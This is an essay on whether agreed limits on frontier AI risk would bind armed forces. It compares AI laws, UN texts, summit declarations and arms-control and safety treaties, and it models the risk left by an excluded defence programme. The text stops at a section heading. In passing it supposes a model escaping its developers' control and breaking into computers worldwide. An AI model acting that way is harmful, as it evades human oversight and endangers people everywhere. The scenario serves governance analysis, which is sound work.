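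The federal government can still weaken these duties by contract, because the law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If the Pentagon's contract forbade the company to tell outsiders about accidents, the company could argue that it no longer had to report them to the state. In effect, federal officials can create exclusions one contract at a time, without California's consent. A company may also remove information from its published documents to protect national security, but it has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

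California therefore combined a narrow exclusion with rules for handling secrets, and the companies that build frontier models for the US military already operate under its law. The law is the best evidence that legislators can regulate frontier risk without exempting defence suppliers. But it applies only to companies, so a federal laboratory that trained such a model itself would have no duties under it.

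### The UN's "non-military domain"

The UN General Assembly has used nearly the same limit in several texts. On 21 March 2024 it adopted resolution 78/265 on safe and trustworthy AI, proposed by the United States. The resolution covers only AI systems "in the non-military domain". American officials had reportedly wanted the Convention, finished a week earlier, to cover national security. The two positions are compatible because national-security work, such as intelligence, is not necessarily military.

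That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology and AI. A later United Nations draft resolution, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), describes the Compact's commitments as "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". The draft concerned two bodies promised in the Compact: a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

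Diplomats tightened the limit as they negotiated. In the draft of June 2025, the phrase described only the Compact's commitments, so the panel might have claimed that it could study military AI. The next draft, dated 24 June, stated that the resolution itself "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. By 17 July, the draft also limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly kept this wording in the final resolution, 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), under which both bodies are "limited to the non‑military domain". The drafts do not identify who asked for the changes, but no government forced a vote on the result.

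The panel has to leave military AI alone even though its annual report is "non-prescriptive" and it cannot require anyone to do anything. It can presumably assess whether a commercial model could help someone make a biological weapon, since that model is civilian. It would have a weak case for examining how defence laboratories contain their own models, although the danger could be identical. The resolution does not mention national security, so the panel has some room to consider AI in intelligence work.

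This limit may reflect the UN's division of labour more than a refusal to discuss military AI. The General Assembly's First Committee handles disarmament and international security, and resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain came from that committee. Governments were willing to discuss both civilian and military AI, but in separate forums. If they negotiated a frontier risk limit through the UN, they would first have to decide which forum should handle it.

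The limit also did not win American support. The United States objected to the panel when the Assembly approved its members in February 2026. The American delegate, Lovelace, said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Trump administration also criticised how the UN had chosen the experts. Both objections would apply even to a purely civilian body.

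### Summits that did not mention armed forces

The summit declarations are closer in subject to a limit on frontier AI risk. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They said developers of these models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The Bletchley Declaration does not exclude or mention armed forces, so read literally, it applies to defence laboratories as well as companies.

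The declaration created no legal duties and so needed no military exclusion, which means the lack of one doesn't show that the signatories meant to include their armies. The statements from the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, also suggest a civilian focus. Companies made the detailed safety commitments there, and ministers warned of models that could help "non-state actors" obtain chemical or biological weapons. South Korea left military AI to a separate summit it hosted that September. France also kept the subject separate in February 2025, when some governments at its AI summit signed a separate declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons.

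The AI Action Summit's main statement, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, caused a dispute about security. The United Kingdom declined to sign, partly because it thought the text did not sufficiently address how AI could threaten national security, according to a government spokesperson quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. This complaint was about threats to the country and does not show that the government wanted rules for its own intelligence services. The United States did not sign either.

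On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The Call probably belongs with the texts that are silent on military use, because its promises concern how developers test models and not who uses them. Signatories such as Anthropic and OpenAI could send an alert about an accident on a military project if their contracts allowed it. But the Call is voluntary and neither the United States nor China signed it, so it does not show what either country would accept for its own laboratories.

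A binding treaty that did not mention the military would normally still cover it, because treaties normally bind the whole state, including its armed forces. A government that wanted to exempt them would have to say so. The summit declarations show only that governments can describe the dangers of frontier AI together without mentioning the military. Before making those words binding, governments would have to decide whether they applied to the armed forces.

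### The counterexamples

The table sorts the main texts by how they treat military or national-security AI.

| Treatment | Laws, bills and other binding rules | Non-binding texts |
|---|---|---|
| Express exclusion | AI Act; the Convention; South Korea's and Vietnam's laws; Brazil's bill; Canada's lapsed bill; US rules for federal agencies; in part, California's SB 53 | Global Digital Compact; UN resolutions 78/265 and 79/325 |
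| Silence | China's 2023 rules on generative AI; the US reporting order of 2023, since revoked | Bletchley Declaration; Seoul statements; probably the Paris Call |
| Express inclusion | US framework of 2024 for national-security AI | UN resolution 79/239; US declaration on military AI; American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons |

China's rules on generative AI don't mention the army, but they cover only services offered to the public. A model that the Chinese army builds for itself therefore falls outside them, and an express exclusion would add almost nothing.

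President Biden's reporting order of October 2023 is a better counterexample. It required companies to tell the US government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected it from theft and what their safety tests had found. The order made no exception for models built for defence customers. But the information went only to the companies' own government, which had good reason to want it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

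The 2024 framework went further, because it restricted the government itself. It covered AI in national-security systems, which the civilian rules had left out, and required agencies to test high-impact uses and assess their risks. It also prohibited some uses, such as taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. So an administration will sometimes accept detailed AI rules for its armed forces and intelligence services, but in this case it wrote the rules itself, let senior officials waive many of them, and gave other countries no right to check compliance.

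In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is the only text in the table in which the two leading AI powers dealt directly with each other on what their own armed forces should do. It covers a single use, which neither side much wanted to give to AI. It is not binding, and neither country agreed to let the other verify compliance.

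## When have international limits on dangerous technology bound armed forces?

Arms-control treaties bind armed forces because governments write them to do so. Treaties on safety, pollution and transport commonly exclude armed forces, usually in a short article on scope. A few treaties partly cover them, mostly where soldiers and civilians use the same material.

The table lists ten examples, counting the two climate agreements as one. A different ten could easily give a different balance, so the table cannot show what percentage of international limits on dangerous technology have bound armed forces.

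| Treaty | What it limits | Are armed forces covered? | How compliance is checked | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention, 1944 | How states and airlines operate international civil flights | No, but states must have "due regard" for civil aircraft | Searches and document checks after landing; accident inquiries | None in the scope article |
| Euratom Treaty, 1957 | Radiation hazards and misuse of nuclear material | No, under a court ruling of 2005 | European Commission reviews waste plans and inspects civil material | The treaty's peaceful aims and its lack of defence exceptions |
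| MARPOL, 1973 | Pollution from ships | No, but states must follow it where "reasonable and practicable" | Port inspections | Unusual design and missions of warships |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Accident risk at nuclear power plants | No | National reports and peer review | None in the text |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | Yes | No inspectorate; complaints to the UN Security Council | To rule out the use of such weapons |
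| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons | Yes | International inspections, including of military sites | To rule out the use of such weapons |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 (not in force) | All nuclear explosions | Yes | Worldwide sensors; on-site inspections once in force | To constrain the development of nuclear weapons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | In part: five states keep their weapons, and others may fuel naval reactors | International inspections of peaceful nuclear activities | The spread of weapons would make nuclear war likelier |
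| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production and trade of chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Yes for new supplies, no for use of existing stocks | Reports on production and trade | To protect the ozone layer |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997, and Paris Agreement, 2015 | Greenhouse gas emissions | In part under Kyoto; Paris leaves it to each state | Expert review of national reports | For Kyoto, American concern about military operations |

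### Planes, ships and power stations

The Chicago Convention sets common rules for international aviation, such as airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences. Article 3, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), excludes aircraft in military, customs or police service from the convention. But the convention still places some limits on air forces. A military plane needs permission to enter another state's airspace, whereas many private planes can fly in without asking first. Governments must also have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their own military planes. In 1984, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, the parties agreed to add an article against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight.

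MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, lets port officials check a foreign ship's certificates and look for evidence that it has discharged oil or other harmful substances. Article 3(3) excludes warships and other state ships on non-commercial service (text from the IEA Database Project, an academic collection of environmental agreements). Each government must still ensure that these ships act consistently with the treaty "so far as is reasonable and practicable", as long as this does not impair their operations. The AI Act imposes no comparable duty on armed forces.

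The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also exempted warships from all its rules on the marine environment. Oxman's *The Regime of Warships Under the United Nations Convention* gives the fullest account of the reasons. MARPOL's drafters had excluded warships because general pollution rules might not suit their design or missions. By 1982 governments also feared that coastal states would use pollution rules as leverage over the passage of foreign warships, especially nuclear ones. A dispute about whether a ship met some standard could force its government to let inspectors aboard or reveal how the ship was built.

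Oxman reports no significant opposition to excluding warships from the pollution rules. Governments did not consider warships a large source of pollution, and the older rule of sovereign immunity would already have prevented foreign states from enforcing the rules against them. The exclusion goes further than immunity, however, because it removes the duty rather than only stopping other states from enforcing it. Oxman had been vice-chairman of the American delegation, which wanted to keep its navy's freedom of movement, so he may make the exclusion sound less contentious than it was.

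Negotiators could have protected military secrets without exempting warships from the pollution rules. Another article of the same convention lets a state withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and a state may also keep disputes about military activities out of compulsory arbitration.

Some navies follow many of the rules even though the treaty allows them an exemption. Hansard (2003) records a British defence minister, Lewis Moonie, telling Parliament that all the ministry's vessels complied with MARPOL, though foreign inspectors cannot check whether this was true. The United States has limited the exclusion in its own law. In the 2015 edition published by Justia, a military ship is exempt from the national pollution rules only if it has unique military requirements and cannot fully comply with MARPOL's rules on garbage, either because the technology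 does not exist or because compliance would impair its operations. These examples suggest that an exclusion may matter little when compliance costs little and a navy wants its ships welcome in foreign ports.

Governments also excluded military reactors, which are much more dangerous than a warship's bilge water, from the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). The convention covers only "land-based civil" nuclear power plants, so it does not apply to a submarine's reactor or to one that makes plutonium for bombs. Two of the worst nuclear accidents before Chernobyl happened at weapons sites in 1957: a reactor fire at Windscale in England and the explosion of a waste tank at Mayak in the Soviet Union. The convention would not apply if the same accidents happened at the same kind of military plant today.

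The treaty text gives no reason for the limit. Governments probably saw no benefit in answering other states' questions about their military reactors, even in private. Secrecy is an unlikely explanation, because the treaty already protects sensitive information. Each party writes its own safety report, the parties discuss the reports in closed meetings, and Article 27 lets a government protect information relating to national security.

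### A naval reactor in Greenwich

The treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has no general exclusion for armed forces, but the EU Court of Justice read one into it in April 2005 (Case C-61/03).

From 1962 to 1996, the British defence ministry ran a reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London, to train staff and support research on submarine propulsion. When the ministry shut it down, the European Commission asked for general data on the plan for disposing of the radioactive waste. Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty requires member states to supply such data so that the Commission can judge whether the waste might contaminate another country.

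The United Kingdom refused, and the Commission took it to court. According to a summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Commission argued that the public needs the same protection from radiation whatever its source, so the duty had to extend to military installations. The British government replied that the treaty covers only civil uses of nuclear energy.

The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed, supported the Commission. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that under Geelhoed's advice governments would have had to hand over the data unless doing so compromised essential national security interests. That exception would have worked much like a restriction clause.

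The Court concluded that the Euratom Treaty was never meant to cover military activities. It pointed to the peaceful aims in the treaty's preamble and compared the text with the treaty founding the European Economic Community, which the same states had signed on the same day. The economic treaty contains exceptions to protect national defence, and the Court found none in the Euratom Treaty.

Silence in a treaty normally leaves armed forces bound, but the Court treated the Euratom Treaty's silence as evidence that they were outside it. That is an awkward precedent for negotiators who would rather not mention armed forces. The Court's reasoning is open to question, because Article 84 of the treaty keeps inspectors away from material that a state is processing for defence, which would be unnecessary if the treaty covered only civil uses.

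The ruling had consequences beyond one training reactor. The British nuclear submarine HMS Tireless spent a year in the port of Gibraltar from May 2000 for repairs after an accident, and the Commission asked what had happened. Agence Europe's *Advocate General Geelhoed regrets people were not informed about nuclear submarine* (2005) reported that in December 2005 Geelhoed regretted that people in the area had not been told about the potential danger. The Court dismissed the Commission's case over the submarine too, in 2006. Nuclear Engineering International noted that the Greenwich judgment left the Commission another possible route to the information, but only with the support of the member states' ministers.

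### Treaties written for armed forces

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibit all parties from developing, producing, acquiring or keeping the weapons they cover under any circumstances. Excluding defence would leave either treaty with almost no effect.

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban substances only in types and quantities that peaceful or protective purposes do not justify. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, and a waterworks may buy chlorine. The Chemical Weapons Convention even allows armed forces to use toxic chemicals when the use does not depend on their toxicity, as with some rocket fuels.

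The two treaties differ greatly in how anyone would discover a breach. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can visit military depots as well as chemical factories. They confirmed the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of which the United States destroyed in July 2023. They could not prevent all cheating. The organisation's investigators concluded that Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons after Syria joined the treaty in 2013.

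The biological treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin did not admit that the programme existed until 1992.

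The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions for both military and civilian purposes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Article I forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (NPT Briefing Book, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). If civilian explosions were allowed, a state could learn how to improve its warheads from a blast that it said was for digging a canal. But the treaty forbids only explosions, so weapons laboratories may still run computer simulations and experiments that set off no nuclear chain reaction.

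Negotiators in Geneva could not reach consensus on the text of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, where 158 states voted for it and only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026). The treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named states with nuclear reactors must all ratify it first. Nine have not, including the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The US Senate voted against ratification by 51 to 48 in 1999. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023.

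Support for the nuclear test ban treaty is nearly universal elsewhere. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) counted 178 ratifications, and Tonga has since ratified it too, according to the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring system. The treaty has the widest possible scope on paper, but it does not yet bind most of the armed forces that have nuclear weapons.

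Those armed forces have mostly stopped testing anyway. In the thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have carried out test explosions. The others have refrained as a matter of policy, which a government can reverse. Late in 2025, both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

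### Treaties that bind armed forces in part

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China to keep nuclear weapons, although they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party agrees to give up such weapons, and this commitment covers its armed forces.

Even these other states may use nuclear material for some military purposes. The inspections that the treaty requires cover material in "peaceful" nuclear activities, and the standard inspection agreement lets a government withdraw material from inspection to fuel a naval reactor. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, would be among the first to need such an arrangement. The treaty bars its navy from having nuclear weapons but allows it to use reactor fuel that inspectors cannot track in the ordinary way.

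The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has no exclusion for armed forces. Armies depended on halons, a group of gases that put out fires extremely quickly. A tank's automatic system can release halon into the crew compartment and put out a fuel fire before it burns the soldiers inside. Developed countries still had to stop producing halons by 1994, except for any uses the parties agreed were essential.

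Armed forces could accept this because the protocol limits production and trade, but not use. Defence ministries can keep filling their extinguishers from existing stocks and from halon recovered from old equipment, and several built up reserves for that purpose. Negotiators therefore did not have to choose between the safety of tank crews and the ozone layer, at least while the reserves lasted.

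The climate agreements had no such solution, since an army cannot recover jet fuel after burning it. The Kyoto Protocol exempted only some military emissions, although campaigners often say it exempted the military altogether. Governments agreed in 1997 that national totals would exclude emissions from military and other operations under the UN Charter, and from fuel for international shipping and aviation, civil or military. Fuel that an army burned at its bases at home still counted. Stuart Eizenstat, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in 1998 that the Defense Department had obtained everything it had asked for. Even with these exclusions, the Senate never voted on ratification and the United States did not join.

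The Paris Agreement does not mention armed forces. Each government chooses its own emissions target and can decide how far its military should contribute. In their national reports, governments often combine emissions from military fuel with those from other sources or keep the figures confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell how much a military has cut its emissions.

### What separates the groups

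Arms-control treaties cover armed forces partly by definition, so the comparison is more useful as a guide to when governments are willing to write such a treaty, or to keep armed forces within the scope of a broader one.

Whether a treaty binds armed forces depends partly on whether it limits an object or a use. A ban on chemical weapons or new halon can apply equally to everyone. Rules on how to run a ship, a plane or a reactor are written for civilian equipment and aims, which gives armed forces a reason to ask for separate treatment. The Biological Weapons Convention is a partial exception, because it allows a culture of bacteria in a vaccine laboratory but bans the same culture in a warhead. A rule that depends on purpose can therefore bind an army if the forbidden purpose is military.

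The safety treaties also include an exception, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments concluded within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including a submarine's. It requires a state to warn others about an accident that could send significant radiation across a border, but doesn't regulate the reactor's design or operation. Governments seem readier to cover armed forces when a duty is light and begins only once the danger to their neighbours is plain.

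Rivals are more likely to accept limits on their armed forces when each gains from the other's restraint. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each had good reason to want the other's gone. By contrast, the American navy is no safer when Russian warships discharge less oil. But the Montreal Protocol covers armed forces even though it gives them no advantage over a rival. Even when states would share the gains from a treaty, those gains may be too uneven for all of them to accept it. By 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was opened for signature, the United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests and India only one, so the Indian government saw the ban as a way to preserve the lead of the established nuclear powers.

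States are less willing to accept limits on weapons that their armed forces find useful. President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before a treaty required it, partly because they were slow and unpredictable and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Anti-personnel landmines are cheap and effective for defending a border, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty that bans them. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, left it in 2025 and 2026. But under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles that commanders on both sides valued highly. The missiles' usefulness may have made that agreement harder to keep. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

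The ability to detect violations affects whether governments can trust a limit more than whether they agree to one. Seismic stations can detect an underground nuclear explosion, so a state that joins the test ban does not have to rely much on its rivals' word. But governments banned biological weapons without any way to detect a hidden laboratory, and disputes over intrusive inspections have since been one obstacle to creating one. MARPOL excludes warships even though aircraft can photograph the oil slicks they leave. Where the Montreal Protocol covers armed forces, officials count new halon at factories and borders, without inspecting military vehicles.

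## What do the exclusions predict for an agreed limit on frontier AI risk?

The exclusions in the AI Act and the Convention suggest that the first version of any agreed limit on frontier AI risk will probably cover only civilian AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because limits on the EU's and the Council of Europe's powers explain part of what the two texts leave out, and neither text deals with a danger that one country's laboratory could create for everyone else. The exclusions are fairly good evidence of what a large group of governments would write into a general AI treaty, but poor evidence of what the United States and China would accept from each other.

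### The case for expecting another exclusion

European governments insisted on excluding intelligence services from the Convention, even though covering them would have placed very little burden on the parties. A service could have tested its software, written up the tests and kept the records secret, because nobody would have inspected them.

A frontier risk limit would restrict governments far more than the rules they exempted themselves from. It might stop a defence ministry from training the model it wants, and other governments would ask for proof that the ministry had complied. That could mean foreign officials counting chips in a military data centre, or testing a model trained on secret documents. A government that would not let a treaty require its intelligence service to keep records seems unlikely to agree to this.

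The research exclusions in both texts support the same prediction, although critics have paid them less attention. Hoxtell reports that campaign groups wanted the Convention to cover AI from the earliest research onwards, and that some asked for compulsory impact assessments at the design stage. Government officials broadly resisted because they feared that detailed rules on research would stifle innovation. They preferred to regulate systems in use, where they expected the harm to people's rights to occur.

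That reasoning does not suit frontier AI. A thief can copy a dangerous model before its release, and the model can escape its developers' control during a test. A limit on frontier AI risk would therefore have to apply before release, the stage that governments wanted to leave unregulated even for civilian research.

Habit could also lead negotiators to repeat the exclusion. The Commission took the Convention's scope from the AI Act, South Korean officials cited the Act to support their own exclusion, and Schwab and colleagues found similar wording in other countries. Diplomats who start work on a frontier limit will have existing wording to copy, and their defence ministries will ask them to use it.

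### Which exclusion shows what governments wanted

The Council of Europe's Statute keeps national defence out of the organisation's work, so negotiators would have left most military AI out of the Convention even if they had all wanted to cover it. The defence exclusion is therefore very weak evidence of what governments want.

National security is different because the Statute does not mention it. The chair's early drafts covered intelligence services, and in December 2023 negotiators were still considering a restriction clause as one of four options. They chose a full exclusion instead. The national-security exclusion is therefore the most useful part of the Convention for predicting the scope of a frontier limit.

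The Commission's lack of a mandate to cover national security does not weaken this evidence, because the member states wrote the mandate and no treaty prevented them from changing it.

American officials, by contrast, argued for covering national security. This offers little encouragement for a frontier limit, because their reasons mostly do not apply to one. According to Hoxtell, the Americans wanted like-minded democracies to agree on how a democratic state should use AI, and they saw the Convention partly as a tool in their contest with China. A frontier limit without China would leave out one of the two countries that matter most, so an American administration would face the harder decision of whether to restrain its own defence laboratories if China did the same.

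The AI Act's exclusion of private contractors is better evidence of lawmakers' preferences than its exclusion of intelligence services, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union did not require lawmakers to exclude contractors.

Neither Article 4(2) nor the Statute would prevent states from covering defence in a treaty they negotiated themselves, for example at the United Nations. A state has full power over its own army and can make any commitment about it. The Council of the European Union has also left room for member states to take part directly in later AI treaties. European governments could then no longer say that their organisation lacked the power to cover defence, though they might still prefer to exclude it.

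### Why a shared danger could change the answer

The AI Act and the Convention protect people from unfair decisions, intrusive surveillance and unsafe products. If Norway's intelligence service tests its software badly, the likely victims are the people it watches. Japan would gain almost nothing if Norway promised to test more carefully, so it would have little reason to offer anything in return.

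The harm from a frontier AI accident would spread beyond the people under surveillance. A model that escaped from an American defence laboratory and broke into computers around the world would harm China as well, and an escape from a Chinese laboratory would likewise harm the United States. Each government also has reason to worry that the other's laboratory might succeed and produce a weapon. Both would gain from the other's restraint, and rivals have accepted limits on their armed forces under those conditions before, as when Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to destroy some of their missiles.

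But the same stakes make an exclusion more attractive. If leaders believe that the most capable model will decide the next war, they will fight much harder for the freedom to build it than anyone fought to exempt intelligence services from documenting their software. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal of 30 November 2026, accepts that countries have a growing security interest in developing the most capable systems. So with frontier AI, a government has more to gain from a limit that covers its rival's laboratory, but also more to lose if the limit covers its own.

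It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the two European texts don't settle the question because neither involved this exchange. Much depends on whether leaders fear an accident more than falling behind, since a government that considers catastrophic risk speculative will see only the drawbacks of a limit.

China took part in neither negotiation, so the record does not show what it would accept. The American position in the record is that of an administration that has left office. The governments that pushed hardest for the exclusions were European. Their views would carry a lot of weight in a treaty open to every country, but much less in an agreement between the United States and China, whose companies train most of the leading models.

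### How current proposals treat armed forces

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) sets out the clearest design for a civilian-only agreement. An international AI organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, after checking that their regulation met agreed minimum standards. Members could then refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to sell that country specialised chips. The design's models include the UN bodies for civil aviation and shipping, whose main treaties also exclude military aircraft and warships.

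The design gives countries a reason to join, since they would lose trade by staying outside. The chip controls might also slow a military programme in an uncertified country, because armies need the same chips as companies. But the design would not restrict how a certified country ran a defence laboratory.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would restrict the scale of AI training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop work on superintelligence. The agreement relies heavily on verification because the members would not trust each other.

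A broad defence exclusion would defeat this plan. If either side could train a larger model by moving the work to an army base, the other would have no reason to stop. Without one, governments would have to accept checks on military sites, where they least want them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes banning training runs that use more than an agreed amount of computation. It draws on both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which treat armed forces differently. A treaty modelled on the first might let a few powers keep their most capable models while everyone else gave them up, whereas one modelled on the second would make every country give them up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals,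 recommends a conditional treaty, under which developers above a computing threshold would have to pass audits before continuing.

OpenAI has moved towards agreements between companies. Its 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority to inspect "any effort above a certain capability" or computing threshold, which, read literally, includes a state laboratory. In June 2026 the company asked for coordinated action that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

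In the November 2026 post, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman ask AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide for penalties.

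Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score means better prediction. A developer can measure it when the main training run ends, before choosing its customers. A company would therefore reach the limit at the same point whether it was building for the public or for the Pentagon. However, a promise between laboratories binds only the laboratories that make it, and no company can make it on behalf of a defence ministry.

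OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed this measure on 22 November and published the company's scores. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures, offering to work on shared measures, and explaining why this one would make a poor limit by itself. The measure describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Kaplan argues that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would encourage laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

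Those weaknesses would make a military exclusion more damaging. A company could stop just below the limit and sell its model to a ministry, whose staff could then increase the model's abilities through reinforcement learning. The score would hardly change, although the resulting model might be far more dangerous than the one the company measured.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

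The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify its risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he recommended building on the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI. The General Assembly has limited both to the non-military domain. Guterres asked separately for a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

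If governments follow this advice, they will probably draft the frontier framework in civilian forums and discuss weapons elsewhere. A defence laboratory that trains a powerful model without putting it into a weapon could then fall outside both. Guterres warned the Council that the line between civilian and military technology is blurring. In September, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) had quoted a warning that "unverifiable and unevenly applied" pauses would not solve the problem. That remark was about voluntary pauses and is hard to read as a demand to include armies, but the objection also applies to a limit that exempts them.

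### What one excluded programme does to the total risk

In practice, a limit has to tolerate some risk, because nobody can prove that a very capable model is harmless, although Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). A short calculation with invented numbers can show how much depends on a programme outside the limit once some risk is tolerated.

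Suppose five companies come under the limit, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. One defence programme is excluded and has a chance of 1 in 100. If the six risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is one minus the chance that all six developers avoid it:

1 − (0.9999⁵ × 0.99) ≈ 1.05%

Now suppose the limit works perfectly and halves the risk at every company:

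1 − (0.99995⁵ × 0.99) ≈ 1.02%

The world is hardly any safer, even though the companies have done everything the limit required. If all five closed, the yearly risk would still be 1%. Halving the defence programme's risk, with no change at the companies, would reduce the total to about 0.55%.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1 in 100. The table keeps the five companies the same and changes only the excluded programme.

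| Yearly risk from the excluded programme | Total yearly risk | Total after the companies halve their risk | Reduction in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.05% | 1.02% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.150% | 0.125% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.060% | 0.035% | 42% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.051% | 0.026% | 49% |
| No excluded programme | 0.050% | 0.025% | 50% |

The exclusion matters little when the defence programme's risk is far below the companies' combined risk, which is about 1 in 2,000. If the programme's risk is 1 in 100,000, a civilian-only limit achieves nearly as much as a limit on everyone. Even if the programme is as dangerous as one company, the civilian-only limit removes 42% of the total risk.

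Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Armed forces currently buy many of their models from companies. A defence laboratory that trains smaller models and vets its staff could be safer than a commercial one. But it might deliberately train a model to attack computer networks, without outside testing and under frequent pressure from commanders to stay ahead of the enemy. It might also be unable to learn from other laboratories' accidents, or to tell them about its own.

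The assumption of independence makes little difference to the total. If the risks overlapped as much as possible, the first result would be 1% instead of 1.05%. Whether the limit changes the excluded programme's behaviour matters much more. If the programme uses the companies' models, and their improvements halve its risk too, the total falls from 1.05% to about 0.52%. If researchers and contracts instead move from the companies to the programme, its risk has to rise only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 98 to cancel the gain.

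### Four possible outcomes

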